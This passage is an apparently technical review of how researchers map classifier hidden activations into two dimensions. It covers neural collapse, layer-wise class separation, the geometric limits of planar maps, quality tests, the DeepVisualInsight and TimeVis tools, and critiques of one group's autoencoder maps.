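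Autoencoders can also find groups in raw pixels. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) compressed MNIST pictures to two numbers each without a classifier, and many of the digits formed visible groups, with some overlap. In *SKYNET*, a paper on neural network software for astronomy, Graff, Feroz and colleagues (2014) also present clustering as a use for codes learned from raw inputs. They warn that training an autoencoder can stall at a solution that always returns the average input. A map without groups might therefore reflect a failed autoencoder rather than a classifier that mixes its classes.

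These controls show that training plays a modest role in the grouping on MNIST and a large one on SVHN. On MNIST, the groups were already present in the untrained network, where 16% of neighbours belonged to the wrong class. Training reduced that to under 2%. In SVHN photographs, lighting and background often affect the pixels more than the digit does, and the untrained network scored only 20.94%. The increase to 67% must come mainly from what the network learned.

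The neighbourhood hit also contains information that accuracy does not. The SVHN perceptron and the CIFAR-10 convolutional network had similar test accuracies, 77.38% and 79.19%, but their maps had neighbourhood hits of 67% and 53.43%. Part of that gap could come from t-SNE, because the neighbourhood hit is based on neighbours on the map, not in the original activations.

Pardo and colleagues did not publish a map of raw pixels or of an untrained classifier. Their MNIST regions are therefore weak evidence that training organised the activations, since much of the grouping would probably appear without training. The CIFAR-10 regions may be better evidence, because the classes in colour photographs are harder to separate by pixels alone, but how much better is unknown without a control.

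### Neural collapse

Training often makes activations within a class much more alike than accuracy requires. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) showed this in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* for three standard network designs on seven image datasets. They continued training for hundreds of passes over the data, long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. They call this period the terminal phase of training, and they call the pattern that emerges during it neural collapse.

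Let h be the last-layer activation vector of a training picture, μ_c the mean vector of class c, and μ_G the mean over all classes. Two tables of variances and covariances describe the spread:

Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Σ_W measures how far pictures lie from the mean of their own class, and Σ_B how far the class means lie from the overall mean. With C classes, neural collapse has four parts:

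- NC1: Σ_W shrinks towards zero, so every picture of a class ends up at the class mean.
- NC2: The class means become equally distant from μ_G, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them, measured from μ_G, approaches −1/(C − 1).
- NC3: The output weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
- NC4: The classifier's choice becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h.

Under the second condition, the class means are spaced as evenly as possible. Three class means form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120° at the centre. Ten class means are about 96° apart and span nine dimensions, so no two-dimensional map can show all ten at equal distances.

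Researchers usually measure the first condition with tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, and multiplying by it works like dividing the spread within classes by the spread between them. For a single unit, suppose two pictures from one class give the values 1 and 3, and two from another class give 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, so the variance is 1 within classes and 9 between them, and the measure is 1/(9 × 2) = 0.056. If training tightens the values to 1.9, 2.1, 7.9 and 8.1, the measure falls to 0.00056. Doubling all four values would not change the measure.

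Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, report this measure of the spread within classes relative to the spread between them for perceptrons with six hidden layers of 4,096 units. In the last hidden layer, it fell from 1.25 before training to 0.004 at the end on MNIST, and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. Even with random weights, it was 17 times smaller for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, which supports the control experiments of Rauber and colleagues without relying on a two-dimensional map.

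Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also found that the activation vectors of different classes came to have zeros in different places. By the end of training on MNIST, about 26% of the last-layer units gave zero for every picture of a given digit. Of the 4,096 units, 2,446 were inactive for some digits and active for others. The ELU units used by Pardo and colleagues do not switch off at exactly zero, although many could settle near their lower limit of −1.

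A likely cause of the collapse is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weights that only preserve differences among pictures of the same class do not reduce the classifier's errors, so they tend to shrink toward zero, and the differences shrink too. This would explain why the activations do not spread out along the many directions that the output layer ignores.

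Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, tested weight decay in about 3,900 training runs on small image datasets and found it necessary for collapse within practical training times. How the decay was applied also mattered. Networks trained with Adam, a common procedure for adjusting weights, often reached the full pattern, but those trained with AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient, did not.

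Pardo and colleagues probably did not train their classifiers to the point of complete collapse. They used Adam but do not mention weight decay. They also used dropout, which Papyan and colleagues removed from their networks, and stopped training if the error on held-out pictures kept rising for five cycles. Both precautions are meant to avoid overfitting, whereas Papyan and colleagues deliberately kept training after their networks had fitted almost every training picture.

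However, partial collapse may be enough to produce groups on a map. When Zhao and colleagues trained one network on small pictures of clothing, the NC1 measure still fell by 97.2% with AdamW, compared with 99.5% with Adam. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) also describes collapse as a matter of degree, with signs of it appearing before the terminal phase begins.

On harder problems, the theory is a less reliable guide to what a map will show. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) gives the ratio of within-class to between-class variance as around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for the hardest task it compares, a subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse on two image and two text datasets within a standard number of training steps.

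Activations also collapse less for new pictures than for training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding on training data but reports that collapse did not carry over to test data for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Rauber and colleagues saw a milder form of this difference on SVHN, where the neighbourhood hit of their convolutional network was 93.83% for training pictures and 85.02% for test pictures. A map of training pictures alone can therefore make the classes look more distinct than they will be for new pictures.

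The standard theory assumes that every class has the same number of training pictures. When class sizes are unequal, several rare classes can collapse to the same point, according to work summarised in *Unpacking Softmax* (2025). Pictures from those classes would then share one region on a map despite their different labels.

### Where in the network the classes separate

Papyan and colleagues studied only the last hidden layer, while most of the numbers in Pardo and colleagues' MNIST activation vectors come from earlier layers. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) extended the measurements to all the layers of a perceptron and to the convolutional layers of VGG11 and ResNet18. They used only training pictures, from five datasets.

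Most layers showed some collapse, and it usually increased with depth. The spread within classes fell steadily through the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening through the last layer. On MNIST and SVHN, choosing the nearest class mean in a fairly early layer gave the same answers as the full network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this happened only in the final layers.

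CIFAR-100 was also an exception because Parker and colleagues saw no significant fall in the spread within its classes during training. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, who copied the perceptron design, found a fall from 48.1 to 0.0013 in the last layer, and the measure kept decreasing with depth, without the levelling-off. The two studies used the same loss function and weight decay, so the disagreement may come from the length of training or details of the calculation.

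Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, examined a 12-layer vision transformer, a type of classifier that divides a picture into patches and passes them through a stack of similar layers. It had first learned from a large collection of photographs and was then trained further on CIFAR-10, where it reached 96.0% accuracy.

For each layer, Athreya and Rosen recorded the activations of 200 test pictures, 20 from each class. They linked any two pictures whose activation vectors were closer than a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. With a low threshold, every picture is its own cluster, and with a high one, all 200 are in the same cluster.

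"Autoencoding a Classifier's Hidden Activations" uses two scores to compare the clusters with the classes. Purity is the share of pictures that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Homogeneity is the share of pictures that are in the cluster containing the most pictures of their class. If 15 of the 20 cats are in one cluster and the other five are elsewhere, the cats have a homogeneity of 0.75. The table shows averages over three samples of pictures.

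| Layer | Clusters | Purity | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 197 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 180 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 181 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Homogeneity is lowest, at 0.05, when all 200 pictures are separate, because each class's largest piece then contains only one of its 20 pictures. It stays close to this minimum through the first seven layers, rises a little, and then jumps to 0.77 and 0.87 in the last two.

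The jump may exaggerate how suddenly the classes form. Athreya and Rosen chose the threshold for each layer by maximising 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity, which favours many small, pure clusters. Putting every picture in its own cluster scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. A grouping with a purity of 0.8 and a homogeneity of 0.5 scores 0.71, so the method would reject it even though it contains a good deal of class structure. A few pictures between two classes can also link their clusters and force a lower threshold. The middle layers could therefore contain partial groups that the table does not show.

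Doimo looked for peaks in the density of activation vectors and found a more gradual change in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The peaks appeared from the middle of the network onwards. A 152-layer convolutional network changed abruptly. Its activations formed a single peak at layer 34, separate peaks for animals and objects at layer 97, and peaks for the final classes only around layer 140. The architecture, dataset and measure can all affect the layer at which classes seem to separate.

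All these studies analysed each layer separately. Joining the layers removes that information, because the squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances in the individual layers:

‖h − h′‖² = ‖h_0 − h′_0‖² + ‖h_1 − h′_1‖² + … + ‖h_11 − h′_11‖²

The table compares two imaginary classifiers, each with 12 hidden layers. One separates the classes only in its last two layers, and the other separates them equally in all 12. The figures are typical squared distances between pairs of pictures.

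| Classifier and pair | Each of the first 10 layers | Each of the last 2 layers | Joined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late separation, same class | 100 | 10 | 1,020 |
| Late separation, different classes | 100 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Even separation, same class | 85 | 85 | 1,020 |
| Even separation, different classes | 133.3 | 133.3 | 1,600 |

The joined distances are the same for both classifiers, so maps of the joined vectors could look alike although the classifiers work quite differently.

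This matters because Pardo and colleagues hypothesise that pictures of a class become more similar from the first layer to the last. Their map can show that these pictures are similar overall, but not that the similarity grows with depth. The last one or two layers, where an accurate classifier has to separate the classes, might account for all of the visible regions. A simple test would be to train another autoencoder without those layers and see whether the regions remain. Measuring the neighbourhood hit for each layer would test more directly whether similarity grows with depth.

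### Trails through layers and training

A trail is a line on a map that joins one picture's positions at several layers or at several stages of training. Rauber and colleagues drew both kinds.

Drawing trails through the layers required a separate t-SNE plot for each of the perceptron's four hidden layers. Every plot used the first layer's plot as its starting arrangement. Independent plots would not have worked, because t-SNE can move whole clusters after a small change in the data. Starting each plot from the previous one would have given the later plots the advantage of a better starting arrangement.

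On MNIST, the trained network separated the digits fairly well in the first layer. Later layers made some groups tighter and moved others further apart, but few pictures changed groups. The shared starting arrangement may explain part of this stability. However, Parker and colleagues, who did not use a map, also found that early layers do most of the separating on MNIST.

Rauber and colleagues used a single t-SNE plot of all the stages to trace how activations change during training. They recorded the last hidden layer of the convolutional network for 2,000 MNIST test pictures before training and after every 20 passes up to 100, which gave 12,000 points. The earliest points lie in the centre and the later ones further out, although t-SNE received no information about time. SVHN and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

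This resembles the 30-cycle map of Pardo and colleagues, but outward movement alone does not prove that the classes became easier to separate. If every activation doubled in size during training, all the distances would double too, but the classes would stay just as mixed. The NC1 measure avoids this problem because it compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. Pardo and colleagues give no such figure for their 30 cycles. Their plot shows lines of different classes diverging, which suggests real separation, but it does not show how much of the movement comes from growth in scale.

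Newer methods handle time explicitly. DeepVisualInsight, for example, trains its autoencoders to keep the maps of successive stages consistent with each other.

M-PHATE, which Gigante, Charles, Krishnaswamy and Mishne introduced in 2019, plots hidden units instead of pictures. It describes each unit at each stage of training by its activations on a fixed set of inputs. It then links each unit to similar units at the same stage and to itself at other stages, and arranges the resulting graph in two or three dimensions. Each unit appears as a trail that shows when it began to behave like other units or differ from them. Gigante and colleagues used these plots to study how networks forget an earlier task while learning a new one. They also found that networks with more varied hidden units tended to do better on new data, a pattern they could see without using any test pictures.

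## What a two-dimensional map preserves and distorts

An activation map cannot preserve every relationship between the pictures. Some distortions come from a particular autoencoder's design, and a better design can reduce them. Others come from the geometry of the plane and affect every flat map, including those made by t-SNE and UMAP.

### Limits of the plane

At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other, and they form an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that distance from all three would lie outside the plane and form a tetrahedron with them. In general, n equidistant points need n − 1 dimensions. When a ten-class classifier has reached neural collapse, its class means are equidistant, so they need nine dimensions.

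A flat map of such a classifier has to show some classes as closer together than others. If the ten classes form an evenly spaced ring, opposite classes are 3.2 times as far apart as neighbours. Moving one class to the centre and spreading the other nine evenly around it lowers the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest to 2.9, but no arrangement makes all the distances equal. So if the 4s are next to the 9s and far from the 0s, the classifier may respond to 4s and 9s in similar ways, or the map may only be showing unequal distances because it has two dimensions.

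The plane also limits which classes can share a border. Suppose that each of the ten classes fills one connected region. Put a dot in each region, and whenever two regions share a border, draw a line across it to join their dots. These lines never need to cross. If the drawing is connected and has V dots, E lines and F areas (counting the area outside), Euler's formula states that

V − E + F = 2

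Each area has at least three lines around it, and each line has an area on both sides, so 3F ≤ 2E. Substituting F = 2 − V + E gives

E ≤ 3V − 6

On a two-dimensional map of ten classes, at most 24 of the 45 pairs can share a border, so at least 21 pairs that the classifier could confuse have no boundary between them. In nine dimensions, all 45 pairs share a border if the ten class means are equidistant and each class takes the space nearest to its own mean.

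This limit affects how to read the errors on a map. If two classes share no border, a picture halfway between them has to go in a gap or in a third class's region, where it looks like a different kind of error. An autoencoder can avoid the limit by splitting a class into several pieces, but the pieces may then look like subtypes of the class. Regions can also meet at a single point, like slices of a pie, but a picture near that point could belong to any of them.

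Neighbouring points are also hard to keep together. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) represents a dataset as a graph that links neighbours, and asks how many dimensions an embedding needs to place linked points closer than some distance r and unlinked points at least αr apart. For almost all graphs with n points, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of n, even when α is below 1, which allows some unlinked points to be closer together than linked ones.

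The theorem is less restrictive for activation maps than it sounds. With α = 1, its general bound rules out a two-dimensional map only for datasets of more than about a million points. It also describes typical graphs, and the neighbour graph of a good classifier is not typical. If each picture is linked to every other picture in its class and to none outside it, the graph fits on a line, with one position per class. Snoeck and colleagues also studied random graphs with built-in clusters and found that the required dimension still grows with the number of points, although their bound weakens as the clusters become more pronounced. A map of a well-trained classifier can therefore separate the classes but lose much of the arrangement within each class.

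### How codes and decoders change distances

The MMD term in Pardo and colleagues' autoencoder pushes the codes toward a normal distribution, which has no gaps, so the map can lose gaps that exist in the activations.

Suppose two equally common classes lie along a single line in activation space, one between −5.1 and −4.9 and the other between 4.9 and 5.1. If one-number codes match the normal distribution exactly, one class can fill the negative half of the code line and the other the positive half, so that they touch at zero. The decoder can still reproduce the activations well if its output is almost flat on each side of zero and rises by 9.8 near zero. A plot of the codes then doesn't show the gap between the classes, because only the decoder captures it. How far this happened in the published maps is unknown.

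*Geometric Autoencoders* (Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht, 2023) shows that a plain autoencoder, which has no target distribution, can also distort a map severely. The encoder can enlarge one part of the data and shrink another without changing the reconstruction error, as long as the decoder reverses the change.

Nazari and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress points on the land surface of a globe from three coordinates to two. On the map, North America and South America each looked larger than Eurasia and Africa combined, yet the reconstruction error was half that of a version designed to keep relative sizes correct. On a map of raw MNIST pixels, the 2s took up roughly as much area as the other nine digits together, and the decoder reversed this enlargement. They traced the uneven areas to the start of training, when all the codes lie close to the origin. Some classes then move outwards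 and spread, while others stay in the crowded centre.

The decoder contains the information needed to detect such distortions. Let J be its Jacobian at a point on the map, which is the table of derivatives of every reconstructed activation with respect to the two code values. A small patch of the map grows by the factor

√det(JᵀJ)

when the decoder turns it into a patch of activation space. Suppose that moving one unit to the right on the map changes the reconstructed vector by 10, moving one unit up changes it by 2, and the two changes are perpendicular. Then JᵀJ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the area factor is √400 = 20. If the factor is 2 in another part of the map, equal areas in the two places represent areas of activation space that differ tenfold.

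The factor does not show direction, so Nazari and colleagues also draw an indicatrix, a small outline around a point on the map. After decoding, every point on the outline is the same distance from the central point. In the example, the outline is an ellipse that extends 0.1 to each side and 0.5 up and down. The map exaggerates distances in the direction in which an ellipse is longer.

To reduce the distortion, they penalize the variance of log det(JᵀJ) across each batch during training. Because the penalty uses the variance of logarithms, the autoencoder can't lower it by simply enlarging the whole map. With this penalty, the ten digits took up roughly equal areas. The same calculations could be used to check any map with a smooth decoder, including those of Pardo and colleagues.

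An autoencoder trained with a UMAP-style objective produced a map that exaggerated how far apart the clusters were, because its decoder contracted the empty space around them. The two-class example had the opposite fault.

### Four tests of a map

Four kinds of measurement can show how much of the activations a map preserves. Pardo and colleagues report none of them, so their evidence that two numbers are enough comes mainly from how the plots look.

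Reconstruction error measures how much information the code loses, but a map with a low error can still have a misleading layout, as the globe example shows.

Neighbour preservation measures the layout. For each picture, let N_k(h) be its k nearest neighbours in activation space and N_k(z) its k nearest neighbours on the map. The score is the average of

|N_k(h) ∩ N_k(z)| / k

Neighbour preservation is the share of a picture's 15 nearest neighbours in activation space that are also among its 15 nearest on the map. If nine of them are, the picture scores 0.6. The neighbourhood hit uses class labels instead, so shuffling all the 4s among themselves on the map would leave it high but bring neighbour preservation close to zero.

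An average can also hide where a map is unreliable. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025) built *LayerFlow*, a tool that shows such measures beside maps of a language model's successive layers. For each point, it can show false neighbours, which are close only on the map, and missing neighbours, which are close only in the original space. It also measures whether the map compresses or stretches distances. They caution that PCA and UMAP can score badly on distances even when the clusters on the map match those in the original data.

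Prediction preservation measures whether the code keeps the information the classifier uses. A researcher decodes each code, passes the reconstructed activations to the classifier's output layer and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. In the small example network, if the dark 1 and the faint 1 share a code and the decoder returns their average, C = 2.04 and D = −0.73. The output for "1" is 0.94, so both predictions stay the same. If the dark 1 shares a code with the ring 0 instead, the average is C = 0.73 and D = 0.86. The output for "1" falls to 0.47, and the classifier classifies both pictures as 0.

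A code can score high while keeping little besides the predicted class. A decoder that returned only the mean activations of that class could score close to 100% on a classifier whose classes are well separated. For joined vectors, a researcher could run a stricter test by inserting the reconstruction of one hidden layer into the classifier, letting the remaining layers finish the calculation, and repeating this for each layer. A low score for the early layers would show that the code had lost information the later layers need.

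The last test is stability across random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two maps may be identical except for rotation or scale, so researchers align them before measuring the remaining difference between matching points, which is called the Procrustes distance.

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. Stability varied widely, and on a dataset of three-dimensional circles, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

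A stable map can still be wrong. Nylund and colleagues repeatedly applied UMAP to points from a single round cloud, where any clumps are due to chance. The maps were almost identical, with the same dense and sparse areas. Adding a little noise to the data before each run and then taking the median position of each point reduced this problem. Noise of 1% or 5% had little effect on other quality measures, but larger amounts damaged local detail.

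An activation map depends on the random starting weights of both the classifier and the autoencoder. Retraining only the autoencoder would show whether the map is stable for one classifier. Retraining the classifier as well would show whether a pattern is typical of classifiers with that design.

### DeepVisualInsight

In *DeepVisualInsight*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) designed an autoencoder map to preserve neighbours, predictions and distances to class boundaries, and to change smoothly during training. They tested it on ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The autoencoder receives 512 numbers from a single layer, which averages each channel over the picture just before the output. The maps of Pardo and colleagues, by contrast, join several layers.

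The method begins by creating pictures on the boundaries between classes. It takes two pictures that the classifier assigns to different classes, such as a cat and a dog, and blends their pixels:

s = λ s_i + (1 − λ) s_j

A binary search over λ finds a blend whose two highest outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most 0.1, if it succeeds. Limiting λ to at most 0.4 keeps the blend close to one of the originals. The method covers all 45 pairs of classes and favours pairs that have few boundary points so far or for which the search usually succeeds. On CIFAR-10, it generates one boundary point for every ten training pictures, or 5,000 in total. But if every class has one connected region, at least 21 of the 45 pairs share no border on the map, so there is no correct position for their boundary points.

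The method then links each picture to its nearest neighbours among the other pictures and among the boundary points, and links neighbouring boundary points to each other. The encoder is trained with the loss from parametric UMAP, which for each pair of points has the form

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Here p is the strength of the link between two points and q is their similarity on the map, which is close to 1 for points that nearly coincide. The first part pulls linked points together, and the second pushes apart random pairs, which usually have no link.

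A second loss trains the encoder and decoder to reconstruct the 512 activations, but gives some units more weight than others. The squared error for a unit is multiplied by

1 + |∂g₁/∂h| + |∂g₂/∂h|

where h is the unit's activation and g₁ and g₂ are the classifier's two highest outputs before they become probabilities. If a unit has a weight of 1.5 to the highest output and −0.5 to the next, its error counts three times as much as that of a unit with no influence on either. An ordinary reconstruction error takes no account of this influence.

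Yang and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each epoch, or pass through the training data, starting from the previous autoencoder's weights. A temporal loss penalises changes to those weights, more heavily when the pictures have kept more of their neighbours since the previous epoch. This is meant to keep the map stable when the activations have not changed much.

The background colours also come from the trained decoder. It produces 512 activations for each position on the map, the classifier's output layer assigns them to a class, and the position takes that class's colour. Positions where the two highest outputs are almost equal stay white. The map shows each class's region as well as the pictures, so a picture marked in the cat colour inside the dog region is a cat that the classifier misclassified as a dog.

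On ResNet-18, t-SNE preserved the neighbours of training pictures much better than any other method, but it was worse than DeepVisualInsight and UMAP at preserving the nearest boundary points. UMAP was about as good as DeepVisualInsight on ordinary neighbours and on predictions, but clearly worse on boundary points, even though its training data included them. PCA was the fastest to fit, but did worse than both UMAP and DeepVisualInsight.

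The table gives the run times for CIFAR-10 in seconds.

| Method | Training or fitting | Handling new data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepVisualInsight | 793 | 0.016 |
| UMAP | 50 | 1,820 |
| t-SNE | 208 | Not possible |
| PCA | 0.8 | 0.035 |

DeepVisualInsight takes about 16 times as long to train as UMAP but is much faster afterwards. Yang and colleagues attribute UMAP's 1,820 seconds mainly to mapping points from the plane back to activations, so someone who only wants to place new pictures would avoid most of that delay. They also give different times for this step in their text, about 16.8 seconds for UMAP and 0.002 for DeepVisualInsight. The size of the speed advantage is therefore uncertain, but DeepVisualInsight is more than 8,000 times faster even by these figures.

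In another experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a classifier on the full set. On the map, correctly labelled pictures moved into the region of their labels within the first few epochs. Pictures with wrong labels stayed longer in the region of their original class, and some moved only late in training. This is consistent with the training accuracy, which was 60.42% after 10 epochs and 88.44% after 200. A classifier that learned every correct label and none of the changed ones would score 90%.

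This could help people find labelling mistakes, but the experiment is only an illustration that follows a few representative pictures. Yang and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels a user could find from the map or how many correctly labelled pictures would look suspicious.

They also plotted the pictures that three procedures selected for labelling. Pictures selected for uncertainty lay closer to the boundaries, and those selected for variety were spread more evenly than a random selection. Both results were expected from how the procedures work, so they give some support to the positions on the map.

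### TimeVis

A series of maps showing a classifier during training can add errors that a single map does not have. In *Temporality Spatialization*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) examined DeepVisualInsight's maps of the last few epochs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, when the classifier had almost stopped changing. One image moved back and forth across the map from epoch 97 to epoch 100, although its activations and neighbours stayed the same. Between epochs 99 and 100, a new bird region appeared near the cats, although the birds inside it had not moved closer to the cats in activation space.

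One cause is that DeepVisualInsight retrains its autoencoder for every epoch, which adds random changes. The temporal loss can also cause the opposite error. It depends on the average change over all pictures, so when most are still, it can show the few that are really moving as still too.

Their replacement, TimeVis, trains one autoencoder on the activations from all epochs. Pardo and colleagues did the same for their 30 training cycles, but TimeVis also links each picture's activations across epochs and trains the encoder to keep the linked points close. To limit the size of the graph of linked points, it selects a smaller set of points from each epoch that still covers most of the data.

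TimeVis took 4,035 seconds for the 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 50,212 for DeepVisualInsight. It was also better at preserving which epochs of a picture's history were most alike. On a measure that relates movement between consecutive epochs to changes in neighbours, it did better on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but worse on Fashion-MNIST. The two tools had similar scores for preserving ordinary neighbours and predictions, while DeepVisualInsight was better at preserving distances to boundaries.

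Neither tool preserves local detail very well. On all three datasets, both kept on average well under half of a picture's 15 nearest neighbours. The territories may be a useful guide to the classifier's predictions, but the pictures closest to a point on the map often don't have the most similar activations.

### Autoencoders, t-SNE and UMAP

The ranking of projection methods depends heavily on what a test measures. Nazari and colleagues compared seven methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and three biological datasets, using raw data instead of classifier activations. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best and 7 is worst.

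| Method | Nearest neighbours | Order of distances | All six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric autoencoder | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Topological autoencoder | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder with UMAP loss | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| UMAP | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| PCA | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| t-SNE | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Plain autoencoder | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

t-SNE was near the top for neighbours but last on every dataset for the order of distances. PCA was last on every dataset for neighbours and had the best average for distances. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes this as a general trade-off between methods that separate clusters and methods that preserve distances across the whole dataset. The plain autoencoder had the worst overall rank, so being able to place new data does not by itself make a good map. Adding a suitable loss improved the rank considerably.

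Grósz and Kurimo (2020), in *Visual Interpretation of DNN-based Acoustic Models using Deep Autoencoders*, made a comparison on hidden activations from a network that recognises speech sounds instead of images. The network has five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, with layers of 100 and 10 units before a two-unit code, and tested the maps on three recordings.

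One measure was distance correlation, which compares the distances between all pairs of points before and after projection. The best possible score is 1.

| Hidden layer | t-SNE | UMAP | UMAP with training data | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.793 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.813 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.804 | 0.807 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.797 | 0.804 | 0.871 |
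| 5 | 0.461 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.791 |

The autoencoder had the highest score in the three middle layers, and t-SNE had the lowest in all five. The autoencoder did well considering that it had never received the three test recordings, while t-SNE and UMAP arranged them directly. On mutual information, which Grósz and Kurimo used to judge local structure, a version of UMAP came first in three layers and the autoencoder in two.

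The autoencoder also had the best Procrustes distance to the original activations in every layer, between 0.896 and 0.952. But random positions scored 0.99 on average, so Grósz and Kurimo doubt that this measure is very informative about the quality of a map.

Adding data changed the UMAP maps. In the last hidden layer, the autoencoder separated consonants from vowels. UMAP did not separate them when it used only the three test recordings, but it showed similar groups when 300 training recordings were added. Someone who had seen only the smaller map might have concluded that the network did not distinguish consonants from vowels.

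### Misreading the plots

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretations were common. One frequent mistake is to treat the distance between two clusters as a measure of how similar they are. The survey excluded computer science, so it doesn't show how often researchers misread maps of classifiers.

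The size of a gap between clusters can be just as misleading. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that strongly separated and barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same t-SNE plot. t-SNE converts the squared distance d² from a point to each other point into a share,

exp(−d²/2σ²) / Σ exp(−d²/2σ²)

where the sum covers all the other points and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. The plot stays the same, although the relative differences between the distances shrink.

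This matters for joined activation vectors because their squared distances are sums over layers. The imaginary classifier separates its classes only in the last two of its 12 layers. In those two layers, the squared distance is 20 between pictures of the same class and 600 between pictures of different classes. The other ten layers add 1,000 to both. If every pair had exactly these distances, t-SNE would produce the same map from all 12 layers as from the last two alone.

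The silhouette score compares the distances within and between clusters and has a maximum of 1. It would be 0.82 for the last two layers but only 0.20 for the joined vector, and the map would not show this difference. An autoencoder wouldn't hide the difference in exactly this way, because variation in the early layers adds to its reconstruction error and competes for space in the code.

Bergam and colleagues also proved that any plot t-SNE can make can be produced from points that are almost equidistant. In one example, they changed the distances among 200 equidistant points by about 1%, and different changes produced very different plots. The class means of a collapsed classifier are close to equidistant, so how a t-SNE map arranges the classes may depend on tiny differences in the distances between those means.

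A two-dimensional map can also hide outliers. In t-SNE, the shares for each point add up to 1 however far away the other points are, so even an isolated point has strong links to something. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. Their theorem does not cover autoencoders, but an encoder can also give an unusual activation vector an ordinary code, since two numbers cannot record every way a vector might be unusual. The reconstruction error may reveal such a case.

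## Sorting hidden units by the class they respond to

The units of a hidden layer have no natural order. In the small example network, swapping units A and B wouldn't change the outputs, as long as the weights that C and D give them were swapped too. In any perceptron, applying the same shuffle to the rows of W_i, the entries of b_i, and the columns of W_(i+1) leaves the classifier's function unchanged. A layer of 200 units has about 10^375 possible orders. Distances between activation vectors don't depend on the order either, so it doesn't affect activation maps, but a plot of the raw activations in an arbitrary order looks like noise.

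The order of the hidden units in a layer comes from their random starting weights. If all the units started with identical weights, training would update them identically and they would remain copies of each other. Random weights prevent this, but they also make it random which unit takes on which role. Pardo and colleagues therefore tried to sort the units of their MNIST classifier into a readable order after training.

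### The reordering method

Pardo and colleagues sort units by expected activation, written E[h_i | H_k], which is the average output of unit i over pictures of class k. To estimate it, they first work out how densely the codes of class k cover each part of the activation map. They then find the mean code with a sum over a grid of positions, running for example from −4 to 4 in each direction:

E[z | H_k] ≈ Σ z · f̂(z | H_k) · (Δz)²

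Here f̂ is the estimated density and Δz is the spacing of the grid. The decoder g turns the mean code into a full list of 2,400 activations:

E[h | H_k] ≈ g(E[z | H_k])

This gives one list for each of the ten digits. Each unit then goes to the digit for which its expected activation is largest,

d_i = argmax_k E[h_i | H_k]

and sorting a layer by d_i places all its units for 0 side by side, then all its units for 1, and so on. For the colouring, every digit has a colour, and each unit gets a mixture of the ten colours weighted by its expected activations. A unit that responds to one digit takes on that digit's colour, while a unit that responds equally to all of them looks grey.

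On MNIST, each digit received a roughly equal share of the units. Pardo and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset has similar numbers of pictures of each digit. They also plotted the expected activations of the sorted network for one digit at a time. Each plot showed a bright streak running through the twelve layers, in a different place for each digit. They interpret the streak as the digit's path through the network. The streaks overlapped somewhat, perhaps because of dropout.

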